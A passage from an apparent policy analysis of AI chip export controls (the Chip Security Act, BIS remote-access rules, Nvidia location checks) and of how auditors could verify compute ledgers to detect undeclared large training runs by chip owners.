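Earlier versions were stricter. The May 2025 bill gave Commerce 180 days to require the basic mechanisms, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). An August 2025 version required a mechanism that permits location verification, so a site audit or company statement might not have been enough (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Under the committee's March 2026 version, which Rehman quotes, the final rule had to include a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still where it should be. Under the June text, the rule "may include" that duty, and owners would first get reasonable time for checks and repairs.

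A registry is also optional. Commerce may keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and may require anyone in the supply chain to provide the information. Rehman argues that the registry should be compulsory, because it could later help verify a treaty. If Commerce doesn't keep one, someone may have to reconstruct years of sales afterwards, which is much harder than recording them at the time.

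The June text states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch or a geofence, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. This is weaker than a ban because Commerce keeps its other enforcement powers. The text has similar clauses for location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, and for chips inside the United States. Commerce could waive the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and that its other export powers couldn't deal with the supply of foreign chips.

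### Chips that foreigners rent

A Chinese company that can rent chips in Malaysia doesn't have to smuggle them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that an October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but didn't expressly mention renting. BIS addressed the omission in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

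Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain foreign companies access to a large amount of computing power. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or one of 22 listed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so 750 of them reach the limit.

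The rule also applies to chips already abroad. If a foreign data centre later starts providing this much access, it needs permission from BIS, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Companies already providing it have 90 days to get a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers have to ask data centres whether their customers belong to the restricted group, and to treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

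The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. The Vanguard USA reports an exception for companies headquartered in the United States that meet reporting requirements.

The 12-million limit applies to the computing power on offer, regardless of how long the customer uses it. A customer with 750 of the example chips could complete a training run at the European threshold in about 13 months without exceeding the limit. Splitting the work among several sites wouldn't let the customer use more chips, because the rule combines the computing power of data centres that share a workload.

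The rule may face a legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export regulations, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. BIS had also backed a bill to extend its powers. Nvidia says it will apply the rule worldwide and supports legislation to authorise it.

The November rule also formally ended a January 2025 rule that could have been a better basis for counting chips. The January rule would have let approved companies build data centres around the world without separate licences. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) says that companies with the broadest approval would have had to report to BIS and keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries. BIS would have needed a count of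 those chips to check the percentage, but it never enforced the January rule.

### None of these requires a log of computing

| Measure | Which chip | Where it is | Who uses it | How much computing it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's requirement | Yes | Yes, by a method not yet specified | No | No |
| Chip Security Act | Yes, for exported chips | Yes, at least that it isn't in a forbidden country | Only if Commerce keeps the optional record | No |
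| Remote-access rule | No | Only the data centre | Yes, including who owns the customers | No |
| Malaysia's planned rule | Imports | In Malaysia | Not announced | No, but power use gives a rough guide |

The 2025 Chip Security bill would have required Commerce to study mechanisms that verify a chip's workload, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. The June 2026 text no longer mentions such a study. It lets Commerce add stronger mechanisms later, but these are meant to detect diversion and tampering, so using that power to require a log of a chip's computing would stretch it considerably.

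### Feasibility and security

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a co-sponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had told him tracking was feasible. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this" (relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

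Foster's account is second-hand, but other evidence supports it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and cites working prototypes on H100 chips. The cost also looks modest. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million. The system would also need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

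The industry's objection that location checks are untested is stronger, since no one has shown that they work worldwide against smugglers trying to defeat them. But the Act also accepts ordinary site audits, so it doesn't depend on location checks working everywhere.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that any built-in tracking feature gives attackers a new way in. The same chips run in American government and military systems, so a flaw could reveal where those systems are, or let an attacker disable them if the feature included a kill switch. The Center compares the proposal to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in it, and few products used it.

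The Action Fund replies that location checks would use attestation features already on the chips, need only a software update and give no access to customers' data. That answers the comparison to the Clipper chip fairly well, since Clipper was designed to expose what people were saying. But a software update can introduce flaws, and the location records would be valuable to a spy.

Supporters defend the Act largely on the ground that it "verifies where chips are, not what they compute". Anyone who later proposed logging power and kernels could not use that defence. They would have to argue that the log reveals little enough to be acceptable, and some of the Act's current supporters might oppose them.

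China objects to the feature because of who would control it. TRT World reported that in 2025 China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia over whether location features could act as backdoors into secure systems, which Nvidia denied. Even without a backdoor, Beijing has good reason to refuse regular messages to an American company's servers, because they would reveal where China's chips are.

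Other foreign buyers might also prefer chips that don't report to anyone. Transformer mentions Huawei as the likely beneficiary, though in 2025 its chips were still far behind in quality and quantity. The Action Fund argues that tracking would help American exports, because Washington could allow more sales to countries where it now fears smuggling. Under the June text, Commerce would recommend such relaxations for chips with security mechanisms. If Commerce grants them, buyers will have an incentive to accept tracking, which Nvidia's requirement doesn't offer.

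### How many chips would be missed

Under most plausible figures, these exclusions would leave Nvidia's requirement covering a small share of the world's AI computing. Suppose Nvidia's chips do 60% of that computing, half of it takes place outside the United States, neoclouds account for 30% of the foreign share, and 70% of the neoclouds' computing is on chips recent enough to attest with Fleet Intelligence. The requirement would then bring signed reports from chips doing about 6% of the world's AI computing, even if every neocloud complied. These shares are assumptions, and Nvidia's announcement gives no total to compare with its 100,000 GPUs.

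**Chips in the United States.** All three US measures are about foreign access, so an American company can train on any number of chips at home without reporting under them. This is probably the largest gap for anyone who wants to account for the biggest training runs, and only a domestic law would close it.

**Older GPUs.** TRT World reported that Nvidia planned to introduce location checks on Blackwell chips and was exploring support for the earlier Hopper and Ampere generations. The Chip Security Act applies when someone exports or transfers a chip, so it would not cover a chip already in a foreign data centre until someone transferred it.

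**Google's and Amazon's own chips.** Fleet Intelligence monitors only Nvidia hardware, so it doesn't cover the chips Google and Amazon design. The Act and the remote-access rule define chips by export category, so they should apply to the two companies' accelerators abroad if those fall into the listed categories. The companies could probably comply with the Act by certifying that they still control all their chips. To account for compute, a regulator would also need signed readings from each of these designs.

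Nvidia's contracts can't cover Huawei's chips, and American export law is hard to enforce on chips made and used in China. Enrolling them in a tracking scheme would require Chinese law or a treaty that China had joined. If Huawei sold enough chips abroad, the US Commerce Department would also have grounds to waive the Chip Security Act for American chips.

The Action Fund repeats an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024. That is more chips than Fleet Intelligence covered in late 2026. Transformer reports that the Financial Times found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. US prosecutors allege that one company bought about $2.5 billion of servers and that about $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks in 2025, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste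 Asiático* (2026).

Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that smuggled shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. A shipment of 10,000 could complete a training run at the European threshold in 29 days if its chips performed like the example chips. A registry would show that the chips had stopped responding, but not what they were computing.

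The prosecutors also allege that the smugglers used replica servers to fool inspectors. A replica with no chip inside can't sign a nonce, so checking device keys during a site audit would expose it, unless it relayed the nonce to the real chip.

Some data centres have no internet connection, often for security. The Act lets them use site audits or company statements instead. Their operators could also carry a computing log out on a disk. At the entry size assumed for the ledger, 90 days of entries take up about 26 megabytes per chip, or 260 gigabytes for a site with 10,000 chips. The entries' timestamps would be less certain, as they are after a network failure.

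### A maker, an agency or an international body

Nvidia could start soonest, because it already has the device certificates, the firmware and a running service. But it would be auditing its own customers. The Action Fund quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia's chief executive said the company had counted every one of the customer's GPUs, yet two governments were still investigating. Outsiders cannot check such a count. Google and Amazon would also be reluctant to send their usage data to a competitor.

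A national agency can punish false reports and collect data from every maker under its jurisdiction. But BIS is severely short of staff, and US chip export policy has changed direction several times since January 2025. Foreign owners might also worry about what the agency would do with their records. The June text would require Commerce to explain how the Act's rules can work in countries that restrict sending data abroad.

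An international body is the most plausible choice for a treaty between rival states, because neither would accept the other's agency or chipmaker as sole record-keeper. No such body exists for chips, and one would depend on its members to fund it, give it access and punish violations. Each state could enrol the chips on its own territory while the body held a copy of the ledger, with both states as witnesses, so the body wouldn't have to control the whole system.

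For export controls, an agency that receives quotes directly from the chips and verifies them itself seems the best of the three. If the agency also kept the original signed records, a treaty body could later check them without relying on the agency's conclusions.

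## Auditing the ledger

No matter who holds the signed records, an auditor still has to work out from them what the chips did. For the example fleet, the auditor would compare 90 days of entries from 100,000 chips with the owner's list of declared jobs, then decide whether the activity those jobs don't explain could include a large training run.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into checking that declared uses of computing are accurate and within the rules, and checking that there were no undeclared uses, on known chips or in hidden data centres. A cheat will look for the weakest check, so an excellent check on declared jobs doesn't make up for a poor count of the chips.

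### The procedure

| Step | Evidence needed | Error it catches | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the scope | Registry, list of sites, dates and declared jobs | Sites or weeks left out | The electricity company supplies a building that isn't on the list |
| 2. Verify signatures and continuity | Certificates, revoked keys, ledger roots and inclusion proofs | Forged, deleted or restored entries | 1,500 chips all skip the same six hours |
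| 3. Match the registry to a physical count | Serial numbers, seals and a fresh quote from each inspected chip | Missing, swapped or extra chips | A rack contains a replica, or a chip that no list mentions |
| 4. Match logged energy to independent meters | Rack meters and figures for other equipment | Under-reported power and replayed logs | The racks used 3 GWh more than the log explains |
| 5. Match logged work to declared jobs | Kernel summaries, and the chips, times and operations of each job | Undeclared or exaggerated jobs | 60,000 chip-days of heavy arithmetic belong to no job |
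| 6. Sample jobs for closer checks | Code, data, saved model weights and a trusted computer | False labels | A repeated piece of training gives a different result |
| 7. Resolve discrepancies | Repair records, outage reports and interviews | Honest faults that look like cheating, and the reverse | Nobody can document the owner's explanation |
| 8. Report | Results of all the earlier steps | Conclusions that go beyond the evidence | The report says "compliant" but gives no limit on what the audit could have missed |

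The owner should put a hash of the job list in the ledger before anyone draws a sample. Otherwise the owner could wait to see which chip-days the auditor picks and then invent suitable jobs for them. The audit should also cover running totals from earlier audits, because a training run can start in one quarter and finish in the next.

Software can check every signature and sequence number, so the auditor doesn't need to sample them. Energy records take more judgement. The 3 GWh gap in the table is 2% of the chips' total, which could easily be meter error, but it is also enough energy for 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The auditor would have to check whether the gap was spread evenly across the racks or concentrated in a few of them.

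### Counting the chips

A physical count is necessary because a chip abroad can relay its answers, and a stolen key can sign without the chip. In Shavit's account, an inspector would compare each selected chip's serial number with the one requested, read its log, and look for tampering with the parts that produce the log. An owner who doesn't want inspectors in the building could remove the server's storage and send the server to a neutral site.

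The inspector has to do two checks. Looking in the building for the chips listed in the registry reveals any that have left. Picking racks at random and looking up each chip in the registry reveals any that are unregistered. An inspector who did only the first check could miss 3,200 unregistered chips in the next hall, enough for a training run at the European threshold in 90 days.

If 3,200 registered chips were missing, a random sample of 92 from the ledger would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Unregistered chips are harder to find because the owner can put them all in one room. The inspector therefore needs access to the whole building, and should compare the number of racks with the power and cooling supply.

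Scher and Thiergart suggest using security cameras between visits, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay in their data centre. They argue more generally that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready yet.

### Accounting for 9 million chip-days

Compute accounting, as Scher and Thiergart outline it, has three stages. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier checks the register, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. For the example fleet, the register might look like this:

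| Declared use | Chip-days | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off or under repair | 450,000 | Rack meters and repair records |
| Idle | 540,000 | Low power readings and random memory challenges |
| Serving customers | 4,500,000 | Tokens leaving the site, and repeats of some answers |
| Training | 2,700,000 | Saved weights, and repeats of some training |
| Scientific computing and other work | 720,000 | Repeats of parts of the calculations |
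| Unexplained | 90,000 | None |

The operator wants to show that no training run reached 10²⁵ operations without permission. The unexplained chip-days are the easiest to rule out, because they stay within the ledger's suggested 1% allowance, which is too small for such a run even if the chips ran at peak speed.

The operator then has to show that every declared training job was below the limit. Shavit warns that an operator could cheat by reporting one long run as several short ones, presenting each run's final weights as new starting weights for the next. He suggests that every run start from weights produced by a known random-number generator and a short seed, so that the auditor can regenerate them. If a developer has good reason to continue training an existing model, the auditor can add the new operations to that model's earlier total.

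The hardest part is showing that the other 6.2 million chip-days contained no training. The operator could make some kinds of training physically impossible. Scher and Thiergart propose grouping chips in sets of, say, 128, with fast links inside each set and very slow links outside it. The outside links would be fast enough to send text to customers, but too slow for the constant exchange of data that training across many sets normally needs. In the example fleet, one set running at peak speed for 90 days could do about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European threshold. An auditor could check the cables without seeing any code. However, researchers are finding ways to train with less communication, so a limit that works today may later be too loose.

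Small gaps in several categories can also add up. A cheat who used all the unexplained chip-days at peak speed would need only another 64,000 ordinary chip-days, or 1.4% of the time declared as serving customers, to complete a run at the threshold. Baker and colleagues suggest a stricter limit for each category, such as half the overall threshold.

A cheat can also exaggerate an honest job. Suppose the declared training really took 2.4 million chip-days, not 2.7 million. The spare 300,000 are enough for a run at the European threshold, yet every chip-day has a label and the declared model exists. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to do this:

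- The owner claims to have run the same job more often than it did. The auditor can look for near-duplicates and insist that they be rare.
- The owner submits code full of useless calculations that the chips never actually did. The auditor has to inspect the code, and Baker and colleagues consider this the hardest case.
- The owner declares answers from a large model but predicts them with much less computing. The auditor can ask for the model's intermediate results, which are harder to produce without running it.

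An auditor who repeats part of a job could also time it. If training declared as taking an hour took only 53 minutes to repeat on identical hardware, the owner would have to explain the seven-minute difference.

### How many chip-days to check

To check a chip-day, the auditor picks one chip on one date, finds the job it was supposed to be doing, and examines the detailed log and part of the job. Let f be the fraction of chip-days that belong to a hidden run, and d the probability that a check on one of those chip-days exposes the false label. A single check then succeeds with probability fd. The probability that at least one of n checks succeeds is:

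P = 1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ

A hidden run of 10²⁶ operations would take up about 32% of the fleet's capacity, and one of 10²⁵ about 3.2%:

| Hidden run | Chance that each check works (d) | Chance of detection with 100 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 100% | Over 99.9% | 8 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 50% | Over 99.9% | 18 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 100% | 96% | 92 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 50% | 80% | 185 |
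| 10²⁵ operations | 10% | 28% | 931 |
| Any size, on unregistered chips | Any | 0% | No number is enough |

The number of checks needed depends on the fraction of entries that are false, not on the total, so 100 checks can be enough for 9 million chip-days. Cankaya and colleagues use the same calculation for hashed network records. If an owner misreports 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of exposing it, however many records there are.

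The formula relies on assumptions that a cheat would try to break. One is that every chip-day is equally likely to be in the sample, independently of the others. Suppose the auditor instead picks one date at random and checks 100 chips on that date. The whole fleet could finish the smaller run in less than three days, so the auditor would probably pick a date when the run was not under way. The chance of detection would be about 3%, not 96%.

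The checks also have to fail independently. If d is 50% because each check is a bit unreliable, more checks help. If it is 50% because there is an even chance that the owner has found a disguise that fools the auditor's method every time, 100 checks give only a 48% chance of detection, and no number of checks can raise it above 50%. Adding a different kind of check would be more useful. The possibility of such a disguise is probably the most important reason to treat the 80% in the table with caution.

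The calculation also assumes that the hidden run used chips as efficiently as the rest of the fleet. At peak speed, the smaller run would occupy only 1.3% of the chip-days, and 100 perfect checks would have a 73% chance of finding it.

In Shavit's original design, d depends on whether a chip saved evidence. If each chip stores a hash of its weights about once every ten days, a chip that trained a model for 30 days has a 95% chance of having saved at least one hash. He calculates that, for an owner of 100,000 chips, inspectors would need 771 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching any run of about 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end.

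Several owners could also split a run. If ten fleets like the example each contributed a tenth of the smaller run, 100 perfect checks in one fleet would have a 28% chance of finding it. With 100 checks in each of the ten fleets, the chance would be 96% again. Shavit therefore suggests that an international auditor treat all the owners as one large owner, which takes many more inspections.

None of this helps find unregistered chips. Their work isn't in the ledger, so f and the chance of detection are both zero. Only the physical count, production records, electricity data and informants can reveal them.

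### Repeating part of a training run

If a sampled chip-day belongs to a declared training job, the auditor can repeat a small part of the job. The owner has to keep the training transcript that Shavit proposed, with the data in the order the model saw it. The saved weights in it, called checkpoints, come with the other numbers that the training method carries forward. The auditor then follows these steps:

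1. Choose two neighbouring checkpoints at random, after the owner has committed to the transcript.
2. Load the earlier checkpoint on a computer that both sides trust.
3. Train on the declared data until the point where the owner saved the later checkpoint.
4. Compare the resulting weights with the owner's.

The auditor's weights will rarely match the owner's exactly, because chips round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. These differences grow as training continues. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reports that different types of GPU can produce different weights even with the same data order and random seed. The auditor therefore needs the same type of chip as the owner, and a tolerance for the remaining differences.

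Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure the mismatch relative to how far the weights moved:

error = distance between the two final sets of weights ÷ average distance that each moved from the start

If the weights moved 10 units in both versions and finished 0.1 units apart, the error is 1%. Repeating honest training several times shows how much error is normal. The tolerance can't be too large, because researchers have shown that a forger can exploit it to make a false transcript pass.

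A match shows that the transcript could have produced the model, but a dishonest owner might have built a different transcript that leads to the same weights. In the simplest version, the owner claims that the final weights were the random starting point. Choi and colleagues prevent this by calculating the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing any item of data changes the seed, so the owner can't choose data to steer the training towards weights that already exist.

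Repeating training takes a lot of compute, so Choi and colleagues also developed a test that takes less and can cover every part of the run. A language model is slightly better at predicting text it has just trained on than similar text it hasn't seen, and this advantage fades over time. An auditor can therefore test whether each checkpoint shows this advantage on the data that supposedly came just before it. Choi and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and on public models with up to a billion. With 1% of the data, the new tests would take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not including any repeated training.

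The test exposed a transcript made by joining two different runs and another with invented checkpoints in the middle. It couldn't detect extra data that the owner had left out of the transcript, because the auditor didn't know what to test for. Repeating the affected part of the run did reveal the extra data, even when it made up only 5% of that part and came from a different source. The auditor would first have to pick the right part, though an unusually large change in the weights sometimes showed where to look. A modest amount of extra data in a few places would go undetected.

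Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested the sampling mathematics directly. They trained small networks and faked the last 10%, 30% or 50% of some runs. A verifier then repeated ten randomly chosen segments of 50 training steps each:

| Share of the run that was fake | Most that should pass, by the formula | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
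| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The highest figure came from an image classifier, for which 22 of 45 fake runs passed. In 21 of them, the verifier did not draw a fake segment. In the other, it drew a segment that was genuine for 35 of its 50 steps, and the tolerance was loose enough to let it through. The image classifier's calculations varied more from run to run, and the verifier also rejected 4.4% of the classifier's honest runs, but none from the other two types of network.

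The researchers also tried to spot fakes from the training statistics that the owner reported, without repeating any of the training. The detectors did little better than chance, because the fake statistics were copies of genuine ones with a little noise added. This is a good reason not to rely on reported logs alone, however detailed they are.

The largest network in these tests had about 500,000 weights, and the fakes were not designed to pass when the verifier repeated segments of the training. The full procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as training the network again, mostly because the verifier trained its own network to set the tolerance. Repeating the segments took less than 1.5 seconds. For a large model, an auditor would have to set the tolerance from much shorter pieces of training.

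Suppose the owner of the example fleet declares a 90-day run on 32,000 chips, for a model with 900 billion weights, and saves a checkpoint every hour. At 12 bytes per weight, each checkpoint is about 11 terabytes, and all 2,160 total 23 petabytes. By Nguyen and colleagues' formula, the auditor would have to repeat 29 segments for a 95% chance of catching a transcript that was 10% fake. That is only 1.3% of the original computing, but a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips would need 39 days to do it. More frequent checkpoints would shorten the segments but require more storage.

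The owner could save storage by committing to hashes of all the checkpoints and keeping only the ones the auditor selects during the run. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that once the owner has seen the last selection, it can safely fake the rest of the run. It seems better to make the owner keep every checkpoint until the run is over, since even 23 petabytes of disks would cost very little compared with the chips.

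The same approach works for other jobs. The auditor can regenerate a model's answers to a random sample of prompts, or rerun part of a physics simulation between two saved states. But Baker and colleagues warn about deceptive code, such as a "training" program that loads precomputed weights from its data. Rerunning that program would reproduce the owner's result, so the auditor also has to check that the code trains a model.

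Reinforcement learning is a bigger gap. The owner can't commit in advance to data the model hasn't generated yet, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply. An auditor could therefore often verify only the earlier stages of training.

### Comparison with nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long experience of checking whether states have diverted nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors use a material balance:

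unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The same sum works for chips. If the example site starts the quarter with 100,000 chips, receives 1,200, ships out 900 and has 100,280 at the end, 20 are missing. Chips are easier to count than plutonium in a processing plant, where some of the material sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error. With chips, the number missing should be exactly zero.

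Computing is harder to audit than nuclear material because a plant can weigh its plutonium again if the numbers look wrong, but nobody can measure again what a chip did last month. Unused chip time can't be stored, and used time leaves only records and perhaps a model, which the owner can copy and hide. The auditor therefore depends much more on evidence collected at the time.

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it can't rule out that a bomb could be made, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. The equivalent for the example fleet would be about 290,000 chip-days, if the European threshold is the right limit. But that limit will fall as algorithms improve. If it fell by half, the auditor would need about twice as many checks for the same chance of detection. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably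 can't permanently stop a given ability from spreading, and see its role as monitoring the most advanced models while others prepare defences.

Auditors also have less time to react. A quarterly audit might not discover a three-day training run until long after the model was trained. Late discovery may be enough to deter an owner who fears being caught, but stopping a run in progress would take daily monitoring of the heartbeats and meters.

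Shavit estimates that a worldwide system covering 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would need about 232,000 chip inspections a year to catch runs of 10²⁵ operations. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021. The estimate depends on every owner taking part and on the registry being complete.

### When to visit, and who should do it

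The Chip Security Act would allow "periodic" site audits. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that the word doesn't require random or short-notice visits, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. The objection seems right. If inspectors came on the first day of every quarter, an owner could keep unregistered chips on the site for the rest of the quarter.

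If the visits came at random, four times a year on average, chips hidden on the site for 90 days would have a 63% chance of being there during at least one visit. With 12 visits a year, the chance would be 95%. Scheduled visits are still useful for a full count, which needs staff and preparation.

The IAEA's Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens inspectors' access, lets them visit many places with 24 hours' notice, and sometimes two hours. Even 24 hours may be too long for some checks at a data centre. An owner can stop a job and delete its files in minutes, though removing 3,200 chips would take longer because it would mean carrying out 400 eight-chip servers. Notice matters least for checks on the ledger, because the owner has already committed to the entries. The auditor can do those checks on a fixed date as long as the owner can't predict the sample.

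Neither the auditor nor the owner should choose the sample alone. The auditor could choose one to look for trade secrets, and the owner could steer the choice away from hidden work. Instead, they could each commit to a random number and combine the two to choose the sample, as in the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose for network traffic.

The auditor shouldn't depend on the owner for its income or evidence. If the owner hires the auditor and can replace it, the auditor has a reason to accept weak explanations. A regulator could assign auditors, pay them from a fee on all owners, and rotate them. The auditor should choose who calibrates the meters, and should not have sold the chips or helped run the site. Keeping some methods secret may also help. Shavit points out that the IAEA doesn't disclose all its methods, and that owners have to commit to their training transcripts before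 they know which tests they will face.

### False alarms and unexplained gaps

If 1% of the checks on honest chip-days raise a false alarm, an audit of 100 chip-days in an entirely honest fleet would have a 63% chance of raising at least one. If the fleet concealed the smaller run and half the relevant checks worked, the auditor would expect about 1.6 true alarms and one false one. A single alarm is therefore a reason to check again, and a second check by a different method, with its own 1% error rate, would remove nearly all the false alarms.

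Most discrepancies should have ordinary causes. If a network fault stopped a hall of 5,000 chips from reporting for 18 hours, the ledger would be missing 3,750 chip-days. At peak speed, the chips could have done about 3.2 × 10²³ operations in that time, roughly what it took to train GPT-3 but only 3% of the European threshold. The auditor could ask for the entries stored on the servers, compare them with the rack meters, and probably resolve the discrepancy in a day.

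If the explanation is unconvincing, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier respond with increasing severity. It could ask for clarification, investigate the particular problem, demand more intrusive checks in a limited area or a temporary pause of some chips, and finally impose a partial penalty. Staff interviews and whistleblower reports would help. In a rented data centre, the auditor would also have to decide whether to blame the cloud company or its customer. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to report violations they could reasonably be expected to notice, so that a failure to report would count against them.

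Refusing to cooperate with an audit must itself be a violation. Otherwise an owner with something to hide would withhold the records and accept an inconclusive result.

Some gaps will stay unexplained even when the owner cooperates. The auditor should assume that the chips ran at peak speed, add the gap to those from earlier quarters, and say whether a run at the threshold could fit into the total. Gaps from measurement error should favour the owner about half the time. Eight in a row in the owner's favour would justify an investigation even if each gap was small, because chance alone would produce that only about once in 256 times.

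The final report should therefore state what size of hidden run the audit could detect, with what probability, and under what conditions. If 100 checks found nothing, and each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a false label, the auditor could say that the audit had a 95% chance of catching a hidden run of 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations on registered chips at the fleet's usual efficiency. To say the same about a run of 10²⁵ operations, the auditor would need 185 clean checks.
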